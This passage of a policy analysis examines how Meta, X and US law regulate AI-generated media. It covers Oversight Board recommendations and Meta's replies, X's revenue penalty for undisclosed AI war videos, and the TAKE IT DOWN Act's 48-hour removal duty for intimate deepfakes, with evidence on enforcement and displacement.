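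Several of the Oversight Board's rulings support the view that general rules suffice. In *Non-Public Figures Need More Protection Over Sexualized Deepfakes*, the Board applied Meta's existing ban on non-consensual intimate imagery to an AI video. In the case covered by Engadget's *Oversight Board says Meta isn't doing enough to fight celeb deepfake scams*, the complaint was about weak enforcement. The councillor's video came down under the hate speech policy, the campaigner's under the bullying policy, and the Haifa page under rules on identity and spam. But Meta had interpreted most of those general rules as not applying until the Board told it otherwise. General rules suffice only if the company interprets them broadly enough and someone reviews the post.

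In March 2026 the Oversight Board nevertheless asked Meta to create a Community Standard for AI-generated content, separate from the one on misinformation. It wanted this standard to cover how Meta preserves provenance information, how it labels AI content and what users must disclose. The request was partly for clarity, since much AI content is not meant to deceive anyone. Rules about labelling it don't fit well in a misinformation policy, where a user might take the label as an accusation.

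The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Fisher, Howard and Kira are mainly concerned with what platforms should take down, and the Board agrees with them on that. It repeated in 2026 that platforms should not restrict content just because it is AI-generated, or even misleading. The Board's proposed standard is mainly about providing information. A policy on where media files come from has to mention AI, just as a food label has to list ingredients, and labeling a harmless AI landscape does not imply that it did any harm.

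But information rules need sanctions, and sanctions make the conflict real. Suppose a user posts an AI-generated scene of a storm at sea, doesn't claim that it happened, and forgets to disclose that it was made with AI. If Meta cuts the account's reach after several such lapses, it penalises someone who has deceived nobody. A second user who posts genuine storm footage from 2019 as this morning's news has broken no disclosure duty, because nobody altered the file. On Fisher, Howard and Kira's view, this penalises the wrong user, and the objection is strong if the penalties are severe.

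One argument for the penalty is that a precise duty to disclose can support a vague ban on deception, because it is easier to enforce. To punish the Haifa page for non-disclosure, Meta needed to know only that the video was artificial, and AFP had reported that about a nearly identical one, whereas punishing the page for misleading the public required a judgement about the war, the risk and the audience. The duty is also easy for honest users to meet, since they know how they made their own videos.

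It probably does not do so at Meta. The company told the Board that it applies the penalties only on escalation and only for repeated failures, and that they may reduce distribution or temporarily suspend some account features. Because these penalties must go through the same few specialists as the High Risk labels, they lose most of the advantage of being easy to decide. According to Bot Mutiny, Meta confirmed that the user who posted the councillor's video received no penalty for failing to disclose.

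Demoting High Risk posts, as some members want, is easier to reconcile with the case for general rules. The High Risk test is based on deception about important matters and covers edits made without AI, so demotion would depend on the harm rather than the tool used.

### Meta's answers

Meta must respond publicly to the Board's recommendations within 60 days, though it does not have to accept them. It answered the Haifa recommendations on 8 May 2026. Khaled Mansour, the Board's co-chair, describes the reply in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Meta responded to the seven recommendations as follows.

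| What the Board asked for | Meta's answer |
|---|---|
| A separate Community Standard for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Review of dangerous misinformation that does not wait for outside partners | Already part of its work |
| Content Credentials at scale, visible to users | Partly implemented |
| Better detection of AI audio, video and images | Partly implemented |
| Provenance data and invisible watermarks on output from Meta's own AI tools | Partly implemented |
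| Much more frequent use of the High Risk labels | Assessing feasibility |
| A public explanation of penalties for non-disclosure | Assessing feasibility |

Meta thus declined the request on which the Board and its academic critics seem to disagree most. Its answer on High Risk labels matters more to how the current policy works, however, because more frequent labelling would have changed the outcome in the Haifa case. Mansour warns that some earlier recommendations have remained under feasibility assessment for more than two years. He also credits Meta with carrying out 75% of the Board's recommendations, in full or in part, since the first decision in 2021.

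The claim that Meta already acts without outside partners rests partly on what it calls "Pre-Reviewed Harmful Claims". Before a critical event, experts inside and outside the company identify false claims that could cause harm, so that Meta can enforce the policy against them at scale. In effect, this turns a standard into rules shortly before they are needed. It should work for claims that recur at every election or epidemic, such as a false voting date, but it is less useful against a fake of a particular street in Haifa. Mansour similarly asks for a response that isn't limited to crises Meta can predict.

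The partly implemented items concern provenance, where Meta's work is incomplete even for its own products. The Board cited a study in which only a portion of the images and videos from Meta's AI tools carried Content Credentials and received proper labels. Better provenance data would help with posts from people who leave the data in place, which the Haifa page would not have done.

In its September rulings, the Board made nine more recommendations and called Meta's deepfake rules "consistently and fundamentally inadequate" (Constantin, 2026, *Oversight Board says Meta's deepfake rules are fundamentally inadequate*). The Board wants Meta to use High Risk labels in more situations, do more to limit the spread of deceptive AI content, raise penalties for accounts that repeatedly share it, and publish data on when it applies labels. One proposal is a warning screen that users must click through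 before they see the content.

On 2 December 2026 Facebook moved some way in this direction. It was updating its rules to limit the reach of unlabelled AI content, according to *Facebook expands AI disclosures* (Hutchinson, 2026). Creators who depend on their reach and post under their own names will probably start to disclose AI use to avoid losing it. A page like the one that posted the Haifa video has no reason to, so Meta would have to recognise AI video without the poster's help, which it could not do automatically in the Haifa case.

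## X's 2026 rule on AI videos of armed conflict

The page that posted the Haifa video could earn money from its viewers until Meta disabled its administrators' accounts. X, formerly Twitter, has a rule aimed at such earnings. The United States and Israel began a military campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026, and fake footage of the war spread on X within days. On 3 March, Nikita Bier, X's head of product, announced that creators who post AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI will lose their share of revenue for 90 days. Those who do it again will lose it permanently.

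### What triggers the penalty

X started paying creators in July 2023. According to *X creates a new revenue model for creators* (Mercante, 2026), any premium subscriber with 500 verified followers and 5 million organic impressions (roughly, the number of times posts appear on someone's screen) over three months could earn money, even by recycling other people's posts or deliberately provoking arguments. A fake video of Tel Aviv in flames could therefore earn as much as real footage, and perhaps more, since its maker can choose how dramatic it looks.

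Bier announced that X would act on a post if it had a Community Note or if its file contained "meta data (or other signals) from generative AI tools" (404 Media, 2026). Community Notes are corrections written by users, and X displays one only if enough raters with differing viewpoints find it helpful. Bier said that people need authentic information during a war and that AI has made it trivial to mislead them. He also wanted to stop people manipulating the payment programme.

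Posters can strip out metadata on X as easily as on Facebook. Doing so doesn't prevent a Community Note, but notes take time and need contributors to agree. *AI fakes about Iran-US war swirl on X despite policy crackdown*, by Chopra, Dubey and Pestre for AFP, cites a 2025 study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, which found that more than 90% of notes never appear publicly. The article also quotes Alexios Mantzarlis of Cornell Tech, who called the rule a "reasonable countermeasure" but doubted that X could achieve both high precision (nearly everyone it penalises has broken the rule) and high recall (it catches nearly everyone who has).

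Precision matters because people also mistake real pictures for AI. Fact-checkers at PolitiFact found an X account falsely claiming that The New York Times had published an AI-generated image of crowds in Tehran. The image was a real photo taken by a photojournalist. If raters made the same mistake about a video, an honest creator could lose 90 days' income, subject to appeal. Requiring raters with different viewpoints to agree makes that less likely, but it also makes notes rarer.

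The rule takes up a few lines of X's help page *Creator Revenue Sharing* and does not define armed conflict or what counts as disclosure. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's X Finally Tries to Stop the Epidemic* asked whether the disclosure had to appear in the video or could go in the text of the post, and noted that impersonators already use usernames so long that the word "parody" is hidden. X also states on the page that it may adjust the policy as the conflict evolves.

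### What the rule leaves open

Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators* (2026) called the rule "notably narrow", although it was the first on X to require disclosure of AI use. The rule has five limits, and each leaves people an alternative that the rule doesn't cover.

The rule covers only AI-made video, but people on X also shared other misleading footage. Gizmodo collected several examples around the time of the announcement. One clip supposedly showed the US embassy in Saudi Arabia on fire, but it was on YouTube by 6 February, before the war. Another, of a "CIA headquarters" burning in Dubai, dated from 2015. A video-game clip of an Iranian plane attacking an American ship got more than seven million views, and the governor of Texas shared it before deleting his post. According to 404 Media, the same three clips from the military game Arma 3 had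 circulated at the start of every new conflict for a decade. The British charity Full Fact identified at least 20 widely shared fakes about the Iran war, and Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict* reports that much of the misinformation was older footage presented as new.

AI-made still images also fall outside the rule, and they were common. One showed an American pilot, supposedly shot down over Kuwait, facing a man with a pipe. It carried SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's generators add, so X had the kind of technical signal Bier mentioned. The image was exempt only because it was a still. Others supposedly showed rescuers recovering the body of Iran's supreme leader, according to *X cracks down on AI-generated war footage as Iran misinformation runs rampant*, a Times of Israel article reposted on QOSHE.

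Accounts outside the payment programme have no pay to lose, and researchers told AFP that a vast number of the people posting AI content on X were in this position. Some of them want influence rather than money. This was probably true of the Tehran Times, a newspaper affiliated with the Iranian state, which posted an AI video of a ruined Tel Aviv during the June 2025 war. EDMO's *The first AI war* records that the video stayed online after fact-checkers had debunked it and it had a Community Note.

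The evidence is thinner for disasters and protests. Brookings' *Generative AI as a weapon of war in Iran* (2026) found surges in Community Notes that mentioned AI after the Bondi Beach terrorist attack and after violence connected with immigration enforcement in Minnesota. Both surges came before the Iran war, so disputes over AI content already extended well beyond armed conflict. PolitiFact covered the war fakes in Tuquero's *False war imagery flooded social media after US attack on Iran*. It also rated as false an X post about a video that supposedly showed a June 2026 earthquake in the Philippines, though the video may have been a miscaptioned clip rather than AI. No one has shown that the rule led any creator to switch from faking wars to faking earthquakes.

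The last limit is the penalty, since X stops paying the creator but leaves the video up. Bier's announcement did not promise to reduce the video's reach. One premium account posted an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa on fire and ignored Bier's request to label it. AFP found the post still online with more than two million views. Creators who follow the rule can also reach a huge audience. An AI video of a missile attack on Tel Aviv got more than 11 million views with a label on it.

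Most of these substitutes were in use before 3 March. Creators could easily switch to them, which is a reason to expect displacement, but their use doesn't show that the rule caused any.

### The general policy X already had

X's *Synthetic and manipulated media policy* (2023) already forbade most of this. It applied to images, video and audio that someone had deceptively altered or fabricated, or had shared with a false context, if they were likely to cause widespread confusion on public issues, affect public safety or cause serious harm. X could remove the worst cases and label the others, and it might also show the labeled media to fewer people.

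In 2025 X merged this policy with its rules on spam, scams and impersonation. It told the state of California in its *California Terms of Service Report* that the merger had not removed or changed any policy language. But the current text, X's *Authenticity* (2025), covers manipulated media much more briefly. It lacks the 2023 list of specific harms, such as voter intimidation or interference with emergency services, and the explicit protection for memes and satire. It permits manipulated media that people share "in non-deceptive ways". X's standard on manipulated media has become vaguer, unlike Facebook's hate speech policy, which grew more detailed over the years.

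| | General policy | War-video rule |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | All | Armed conflict |
| Media | Any | Video |
| Technique | Any, including a false caption on real footage | AI only |
| Accounts | All | Creators whom X pays |
| Test | Deception, plus possible confusion on public issues, danger to public safety or serious harm | AI made the video and the poster did not say so |
| Consequence | From reduced reach to deletion or suspension of the account | 90 days without pay, then no pay at all |

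The general policy covers the old embassy clip, the game footage and the picture of the pilot if they could cause confusion or harm, and it would cover a fake bursting dam on the same terms. But under the policy, X might not act when it cannot reliably determine whether media are misleading. That is often the case in the first days of a war, so the policy is weakest at the time when false footage spreads fastest.

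### Why X added a narrow rule

X has not explained why its general policy was insufficient, but the form of the new rule suggests several reasons. One is that reviewers can apply it quickly because, as with Meta's duty to disclose, they need to know only whether AI made the video and whether the poster said so. Volunteers who write Community Notes do part of that work at no cost to the company.

Creators also know what the rule requires and what happens if they break it. eWEEK's *X Suspends Creators for Unlabeled AI War Content* argues that "label it or lose payouts" is a clearer signal than a warning that X might reduce a post's reach.

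The penalty is easy to apply and fairly easy to undo. If X suspends payments by mistake, it can restore them, but a news video wrongly deleted during an air raid has lost most of its value by the time an appeal succeeds. Withholding money may also suit X politically. The Express Tribune's *X suspends revenue sharing for undisclosed AI war videos* (2026) notes that since Elon Musk bought X in 2022, the company has largely tried to remove its misinformation policies, which it regards as censorship.

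The rule mainly targets the motive X believes is behind the fakes. Bier said that nearly everyone posting them was "looking to game monetization" and had no apparent political aim. His main example was a man in Pakistan who ran 31 accounts posting AI war videos. All of them had been hacked, and their usernames were changed on 27 February, the day before the war began, to "Iran War Monitor" or something similar. But the general policy already bans hacking accounts and using several of them to push similar content. X could have suspended all 31 without considering whether the videos were AI-made or what they were about, much as Meta dealt with the Haifa page.

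How much the rule deters someone depends on what they have to lose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a creator earns $500 a month from ordinary posts and can make an extra $150 with an unlabelled fake. A 90-day suspension costs $1,500, so the creator loses money on average if the chance of a penalty is above 10%. A man with 31 hacked accounts can absorb the loss of one, and since the accounts aren't his, he has no honest income to protect. The rule should therefore work best on established creators tempted by an occasional fake. Even for them, the chance of a penalty might be below 10% if X relies mainly on notes that rarely appear, though a viral fake probably attracts more notes than most posts do.

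Supporters of the rule make modest claims for it. Sarah Rogers, a senior State Department official, called it a "great complement" to Community Notes, which already reduced a post's reach and therefore its earnings. The rule also threatens the account's future income. Copeland reports in the BBC article *AI-generated Iran war videos surge as creators use new tech* that Mahsa Alimardani of the Oxford Internet Institute saw "a notable signal" that X had recognised a big problem.

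TechCrunch's *X says it will suspend creators from revenue-sharing program* judged the rule "only a limited fix", because creators could still earn from AI-made political misinformation and from deceptive product promotions. The commentator Matt Walsh asked why X did not suspend anyone who shared undisclosed AI content of any kind. Gizmodo answered that Musk expects most of what people watch to be AI-generated within a few years. A rule covering every topic would also apply to an enormous number of harmless clips, which X may not have wanted to police. In March, X was testing an optional switch that let users mark any post as containing AI content.

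The rule is as limited as its critics say, but it can still be worth having if Bier is right about motive. The best outside evidence on motive is inconclusive. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, examined two coordinated networks on X in *How pro-Iran networks gained a billion views on war propaganda* (2026) and could not tell whether they were seeking money or promoting a cause. One consisted mostly of accounts in South and Southeast Asia and relied on clickbait questions such as "do you stand with Iran", which suggests a commercial motive. But Iranian embassies shared posts from the other, and Brookings argues that Iran's government uses AI fakes to make up for its military weakness.

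### What happened after March

AI fakes of the war kept spreading after the announcement. EBU's *AI on the frontlines* reports that on 4 March Shayan Sardarizadeh of BBC Verify said the war might already have broken the record for viral AI videos and images. About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of ISD told AFP that his feeds were "still flooded" with AI content about the war. He pointed to an AI clip of an Iranian "nuclear-capable" strike, posted by an account eligible for payment, that had more views than Bier's message.

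The 41 accounts ISD identified in the two networks received more than a billion views from 28 February to 27 March, and the rule was in force for all but the first three days of that period. That total includes views of rumours and ordinary posts as well as AI footage. One network's most viewed post listed the countries whose ships could pass through the Strait of Hormuz. Unlabelled AI videos of captured American soldiers and downed jets still drew millions of views, which ISD took as evidence of inconsistent enforcement. X later removed many of the accounts, though ISD could not tell whether X knew they belonged to networks.

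X wrote the war-video rule for its revenue-sharing programme, which it closed on 7 September 2026. According to Pavithran (2026), in *New rules revealed*, X closed the programme because its incentives had become "misaligned" and some creators were reusing other people's work. The replacement keeps the rule almost word for word, according to X's *Original Content Rewards Program* (2026). It also excludes from payment any post that contains misleading content or has a helpful Community Note, whatever the topic or technique.

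X now backs up the narrow rule with a general standard when it decides what creators earn, an arrangement close to Weisbach's design for the tax code. Old war footage that a creator downloads and reposts earns nothing because it is not original. An AI-made video of a flood could pass as original because its maker produced it, so X would have to recognise it as misleading to withhold payment. A post that fails the standard loses only its own earnings, while a creator who posts an undisclosed AI war video loses three months of earnings. X can also remove creators from the programme for repeated or serious breaches. Neither the rule nor the standard affects accounts that don't seek payment.

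### Measuring the effect

No one appears to have measured whether the rule reduced AI war footage on X. The New York Times identified more than 110 different AI fakes in the war's first two weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI-generated war footage is going viral while real satellite imagery disappears*, but the newspaper counted across X, TikTok, Facebook and similar platforms and did not compare the days before and after 3 March.

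The Brookings data come closest, because X publishes all Community Notes, including those it never displays. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analyzed the data, found more than 5,000 notes mentioning AI since the start of the war. The share of all notes that mention AI rose from 1.5% around the 2024 US election to 7% or 8% in the two months before April 2026. A note that mentions AI does not prove that AI made the post, and the search terms included broad words such as "bot". The rule may also have inflated the count, since users who knew that a note could cost a creator money had a new reason to write one.

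X is better placed to answer, but it did not respond when AFP asked how many accounts it had cut off. It can produce such figures, since Bier said in July 2026 that X had found 1.5 million stolen posts in its latest payment cycle, according to the Ukrainian report *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент* (Сизов, 2026). A similar count for war videos would show how often X applied the rule. The first 90-day suspensions ended around 1 June, so X can also see how many of those creators broke the rule again.

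Estimating the rule's effect requires a comparison group, and unpaid accounts can serve as one because the rule is narrow and threatens only paid accounts. Suppose that paid accounts posted 400 undisclosed AI war videos in the week before the rule and 200 in a week soon after, while unpaid accounts went from 300 to 240. Unpaid accounts fell by 20%, perhaps because the news had slowed. The same fall would have left paid accounts at 320, so the rule prevented about 120 videos. If those paid accounts also posted 90 more AI stills and recycled clips than expected, three-quarters of the blocked activity moved to another format or technique (d = 0.75).

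The war was three days old when the rule came, so there was no normal week before it to use as a baseline. June 2025 is a poor substitute because video generators have improved so much since. Outsiders also can't tell which accounts X pays, since a blue check shows only that an account has a premium subscription. X could identify the paid accounts from its payment records, and it could compare creators just above and just below the 5 million impressions that the old programme required.

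## Intimate deepfakes and the 48-hour removal rule

Rules on intimate deepfakes rely on removal and punishment because a label does little for a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body. Her colleagues and other viewers still see the picture, even if they know it is fake. By contrast, X lets a creator keep earning from an AI video of a missile strike as long as the post carries a label.

Intimate deepfakes are the strongest case for a narrow category rule. Almost nobody defends the content, and consent gives lawmakers a fairly clear line. Reviewers don't need to verify outside events, such as what happened at a dam or in Haifa.

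The US *TAKE IT DOWN Act*, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. That provision took effect immediately. The Act also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a request. Platforms had a year to prepare, so this requirement took effect on 19 May 2026.

### What the Act covers

The Act calls a deepfake a "digital forgery". It means an intimate picture or video of an identifiable person that someone made with AI, other software or any other technological means, and that a reasonable person could not tell from an authentic one. Altered real photographs count. The definition is close to technology-neutral, so it covers a skilful Photoshop job as well as the output of an image generator. It does not cover cartoons or obviously clumsy fakes.

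The Act takes its definition of "intimate" from a 2022 statute that covers, roughly, exposed genitals or female nipples and sexually explicit conduct. A realistic fake of a classmate in a transparent dress may meet that definition, depending on what shows through, but one of her in a bikini does not, even if it humiliates her.

For a forgery of an adult, a prosecutor has to prove that the defendant knowingly published it online and that four further conditions hold:

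- the person shown did not consent to publication;
- she had not voluntarily exposed what the image depicts in a public or commercial setting;
- the image is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher intended harm, or the publication caused it, whether psychological, financial or reputational.

Consent means an affirmative, conscious and voluntary authorisation, free from force, fraud or coercion. Agreeing to the making of an image, or sending it to a partner, is not consent to its publication. If the person shown is under 18, the prosecutor must instead prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse or gratify anyone's sexual desire. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors. Threatening to publish a forgery is a separate crime.

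Parts of the criminal provision therefore work as a narrow standard. A court has to decide what counts as a matter of public concern and whether reputational harm occurred, and nobody can settle either from the image alone. The need for judgment matters less here than it would in a platform's policy, because criminal courts decide few cases and take months over each.

The crime is also limited to publishing, so someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague and keeps it on their own computer has not committed this offence. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Act applies to people who use an "interactive computer service", a term that covers most online applications.

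### How the removal duty works

The removal duty is much closer to a pure rule. It applies to public websites and apps that mainly host their users' content, and to any site that regularly publishes non-consensual intimate images. Email and broadband providers are exempt, as are sites that mostly publish material they choose themselves.

A platform must provide a process for removal requests and explain it in plain language. A request must be in writing and include a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement that the person believes in good faith that it is non-consensual, and contact details. An authorised representative may send the request. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours, and make reasonable efforts to find and remove known identical copies.

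The two parts of the Act ask for quite different things.

| | Crime of publishing a forgery of an adult | Platform's removal duty |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who publishes | Platforms with user content |
| What starts the process | A prosecution | A signed request |
| Consent | The prosecutor proves that it was absent | The requester states in good faith that it was absent |
| Harm | Necessary | Irrelevant |
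| Matter of public concern | A reason not to convict | Not mentioned |
| Who enforces | Justice Department and courts | Federal Trade Commission |
| Maximum penalty | Two years in prison, a fine or both | $53,088 for each violation |

No classifier can tell from an image whether the woman shown agreed to it. Congress instead made removal depend on a written request. A platform has to check that the request is complete, that the image is intimate and that it plausibly shows the requester. It doesn't have to determine whether AI made the image, because the duty applies to both real and fake images.

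Platforms need not search for the images until somebody requests removal, so the person in the picture usually has to find them. Identical copies are a partial exception, but a re-edited copy may not count as identical, and the same image on another site needs a new request.

### Enforcement since May 2026

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can treat a platform that fails to reasonably comply as having broken one of its rules on unfair or deceptive practices. In the week before the deadline, its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, wrote to 15 large companies, including Alphabet, Apple, Meta, Reddit, TikTok and X. On 19 May the FTC (2026) announced that enforcement had begun and opened a website, TakeItDown.ftc.gov, for complaints about platforms that had ignored removal requests. The FTC's *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) suggests that companies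 give every request a confirmation number and send victims updates.

The next day the FTC sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. The FTC wrote that the companies appeared to lack a process for victims to request removal. It did not accuse them of making the images, because the Act does not forbid that. A company could in principle resolve the complaint about removal by adding a form, though it could still face criminal liability under the Act if it publishes forgeries without consent.

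The Justice Department went further against publishers in June 2026, when it seized several domains that it said had carried forged nude and sexual images of women without their consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

On 23 September the FTC was still explaining to the public how to complain, in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It appears to have filed no lawsuit over the 48-hour duty by early December. Six months is a short time for a federal agency to investigate and sue, so the absence of a case is weak evidence about compliance. But platforms don't yet know what counts as a "reasonable" failure, and the first case will probably clarify that more than the guidance has.

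For *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*, reporters at Indicator, a publication about online deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May. They found some way to request removal on all but one, Apple, but several of these options were hard to find or use. Bluesky put deepfake nudes under "Adult content" and seemed to offer no way to request removal without an account, which many victims do not have. A student at Cornell Tech found that advertisements for paid removal services can push the official forms down the search results.

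### Whether platforms will remove too much

The main objection to the Act is that it gives platforms an incentive to grant invalid requests. A platform risks a penalty of up to $53,088 if it wrongly refuses a request but nothing if it wrongly grants one, because the Act protects good-faith removals even if the image turns out to be lawful. Unlike US copyright law, the Act has no procedure for the person who posted the image to contest the removal, and no penalty for a false request.

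Suppose, for illustration, that a moderator thinks a removal request has a 2% chance of being valid, and that the FTC would pursue one wrongful refusal in 20. Refusing the request then costs the platform about $53 on average (0.02 × 0.05 × $53,088), far more than most single posts are worth to it. Paying someone to review requests carefully would add to the cost, so the cheapest policy is to remove everything reported through the form.

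Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that the 48-hour rule creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use the process against trans people, sex workers who post consensual material, and political speech the administration dislikes. Trump told Congress that he would use the bill himself, saying that nobody gets treated worse online than he does. The removal duty has no exception for matters of public concern that a platform could cite when it receives a request about a satirical image of a politician. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy & Technology made a similar point to CyberScoop. CyberScoop also reported the view that the FTC has little experience regulating content moderation.

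Pfefferkorn also worries about selective enforcement. She expects platforms close to the administration, X in particular, to face few consequences whether or not they comply, while politically weaker companies hurry to look diligent. A precise rule does not prevent this, and a rule enforced this selectively works like a standard.

Supporters of the Act can answer part of the objection. A platform may reject a request that lacks a signature or concerns an image that is not intimate, and the FTC can punish only a failure to comply "reasonably". Wrongly leaving up a fake nude is also harder to undo than wrongly removing a consensual photograph, because the platform can restore the photograph but cannot make people forget the fake. Still, a wrongful removal may cost a sex worker income if she depends on her posts, and the photograph is restored only if the platform agrees to reconsider.

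Tech Policy Press' *The TAKE IT DOWN Act is US Law* accepts that abusive requests are a real risk, including to the Act's own credibility. It argues that companies should build processes that distinguish consensual material and use their complaint data to become more accurate. Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* asks them to put the figures in their transparency reports. If a platform's figures showed that it removed 98% of reported images, and a sample showed that a fifth of the requests were bogus, the objection about over-removal would be right in practice as well as in theory. Incentives of this kind push towards over-removal, but nobody outside the companies yet knows how far.

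### What made X remove deepfake nudes in 2024

Before the Act, victims in the United States depended on platforms' own policies or on copyright law. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) at the University of Michigan compared these two routes on X in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*. They generated 50 realistic nude images of people who did not exist and posted them from ten accounts. Posing as the person shown, they then reported half the images as non-consensual nudity, which X's policy prohibited, and half as copyright infringement.

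X removed all 25 images in the copyright group within 25 hours and temporarily suspended the five accounts that had posted them. Over the next three weeks it removed none of the 25 images in the other group, and it didn't penalise or notify the accounts that had posted them.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the wording of X's policy cannot explain it, because the policy covered the images. Copyright law is a possible explanation. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act requires platforms to act promptly on valid notices, and a platform that ignores them can become liable for its users' infringements. X received more than 150,000 such notices in 2021, so it had staff and software ready to process them. No comparable law applied to reports of non-consensual nudity. Li, the lead author, told Noor Hindi of the university's news service that "X responds to legal pressure, not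 to their own stated policies" (Hindi, 2026, *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*).

Copyright was always a poor substitute because it belongs to whoever took the picture. It helps a woman whose former partner leaks her selfie, but usually not one whose partner filmed her. She also has to give her full name and address to make a claim. Yet copyright claims worked every time, while a policy written for this harm never worked.

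The audit suggests that whether a policy is narrow or general may matter less than whether an outsider can punish the company for doing nothing. Meta's handling of the Haifa video and the Scottish councillor also suggests this, since in both cases the policy teams looked at the post only after the Oversight Board had taken the case. But the audit covered only 50 images on one platform, and the two types of report differed in more than their legal backing. They went through different forms and probably to different teams, and an established process can be fast for reasons other than legal pressure.

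Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Michigan experiment since the 48-hour duty gained legal force. Indicator checked whether the forms existed, but not what happened to the images that people reported through them. The Michigan method would suit this question well, because images of fictional people put no victim at risk. Adding a third group of images, reported under the Act, would show whether X now treats those reports like copyright complaints.

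### When the person shown has not complained

Some victims never send a removal request. The Oversight Board ruled on such a case in June 2026, in which the obstacle was proof. In September 2025 an Instagram user posted an eight-second video, reportedly AI-made, of a woman adjusting a tight dress so that her underwear showed in a few frames. Two users reported it. One, a friend of the woman, said the video impersonated her without her consent and that she had already closed her account. Nobody at Meta reviewed the reports or the appeal.

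According to the Oversight Board's *Reported AI-Generated Sexualized Video*, Meta's policy has three conditions. The imagery must be non-commercial and come from a private setting. The person shown must be nude or nearly nude, engaged in sexual activity or in a sexually suggestive pose. There must also be a sign that the person did not consent. Meta accepted three kinds of sign: a vengeful context such as the caption, confirmation from an independent source such as the police or the press, or a report from the person shown.

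Meta's specialists decided that the video could stay up for adults. They said they had no indication that the woman was "a real person" because she had not reported it. If she had, the video would have broken the policy. But she had left Instagram to get away from the images, so she was not there to report the video, and the policy did not protect her.

The Board ordered Meta to remove the video and held that AI-made sexualised impersonation is non-consensual by default. It argued that a private person has only one realistic way to prove lack of consent, which is to report the image herself. The police may decline to act, and newspapers rarely write about her. The Board made three new recommendations:

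- Meta should treat evidence that a post is an AI-made sexualised impersonation of a real person as a sign of non-consent.
- Users should be able to name "connected accounts", such as friends or relatives, that can report on their behalf.
- Reporting forms everywhere should list this kind of impersonation as a category of its own.

Meta told the Board that it cannot reliably check whether a third party speaks for the person shown, and that false claims could lead it to delete images that consenting adults had shared. Connected accounts would address this problem fairly well, because the user would choose them beforehand. They would have helped in this case only if the woman had set one up before closing her account. Some Board members wanted Meta to accept reports from people who recognise someone who has no account.

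The presumption of non-consent is a larger change. It means Meta has to judge whether an image is an AI-made impersonation of a real person, which it can sometimes do, instead of whether the person consented, which it cannot. The Board had conceded in an earlier case that such a presumption may occasionally remove an image that the person had consented to, but it thought the harm of leaving non-consensual images up was much greater. It also rejected two lesser remedies, labels and an adults-only setting. Labels do not help because the harm comes from people sharing and viewing the image, and an adults-only setting still lets it circulate.

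The US Act would probably not have helped the woman either. Its definition of nudity does not cover visible underwear, and someone with her authorisation would have had to sign a request. Meta's own policy defined intimate images more broadly but required more proof. Engadget's *The Oversight Board says Meta needs to do more* reports that when the Board ruled, only residents of Texas and Florida could use Meta's special form that lists deepfakes as a reason for reporting. Meta said it was extending the form to the rest of the United States.

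### After MrDeepfakes closed

Removing an image from Instagram helps the woman in it even if the man who made it posts it somewhere else, because fewer people she knows will see it there. How much removal helps depends on how much of this material moves to other platforms. Theory predicted that people with a particular target would move to another platform rather than change topic, and the closure of MrDeepfakes is the best available test of that prediction.

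The site was one of the largest for sharing and requesting sexual deepfakes. It grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban on its deepfakes forum, opening a week later. It shut down on 5 May 2025, a week after the House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, and said that a critical service provider had permanently withdrawn. Nobody has confirmed that the bill was the cause.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025. The sites were the anonymous forum 4chan and two pornographic sites that they call A and B to avoid advertising them. They compared each deepfake section with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other pornographic sections on the same site, chosen because it had closely followed the deepfake section before the end of April. The estimated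 effect is the gap between the deepfake section and the mix after April.

| Section | Average weekly gap after April 2025 | Largest divergence of any section tested? |
|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes: posts | +737 | Yes |
| Site A, deepfakes: newly active contributors | +111 | Yes |
| Site B, "AI-generated": posts | +103 | Yes |
| Site B, "AI-generated": newly active contributors | +11 | Yes |
| Site B, "Fakes": posts | +17 | No |
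| Site B, "Celebrities": posts | −65 | No |
| 4chan, adult requests: posts | +3,294 | Yes |

The last column gives the significance test. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro treated each of the other sections in turn as if the law had targeted it, and checked whether any diverged from its own comparison as much as the deepfake section did. Only ten sections were available on 4chan, so even the top rank gives a probability of one in ten, which is weak evidence. They also read 1,000 sampled opening posts from the 4chan deepfake section and classified 86% as requests for sexual deepfakes. Posters often described the people they wanted to see as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

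Activity plainly did not fall, but it is less certain that it moved there from MrDeepfakes. Site A began to diverge from its comparison in mid-March, before the House vote and around a British compliance deadline, and 4chan was returning from an 11-day outage at the time of the vote. Image generators were also improving throughout 2025. That would raise the number of deepfakes relative to ordinary pornography even without the law or the closure, so using ordinary pornography as the comparison cannot remove the effect.

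The size of the increase suggests growth as well. Earlier researchers counted 48,734 posts on MrDeepfakes, about 134 a week over seven years. The gap on site A alone is more than five times that. MrDeepfakes may have been busier towards the end, but its users could hardly account for the whole rise. The rest must be activity that would have appeared anyway or that publicity about the law attracted.

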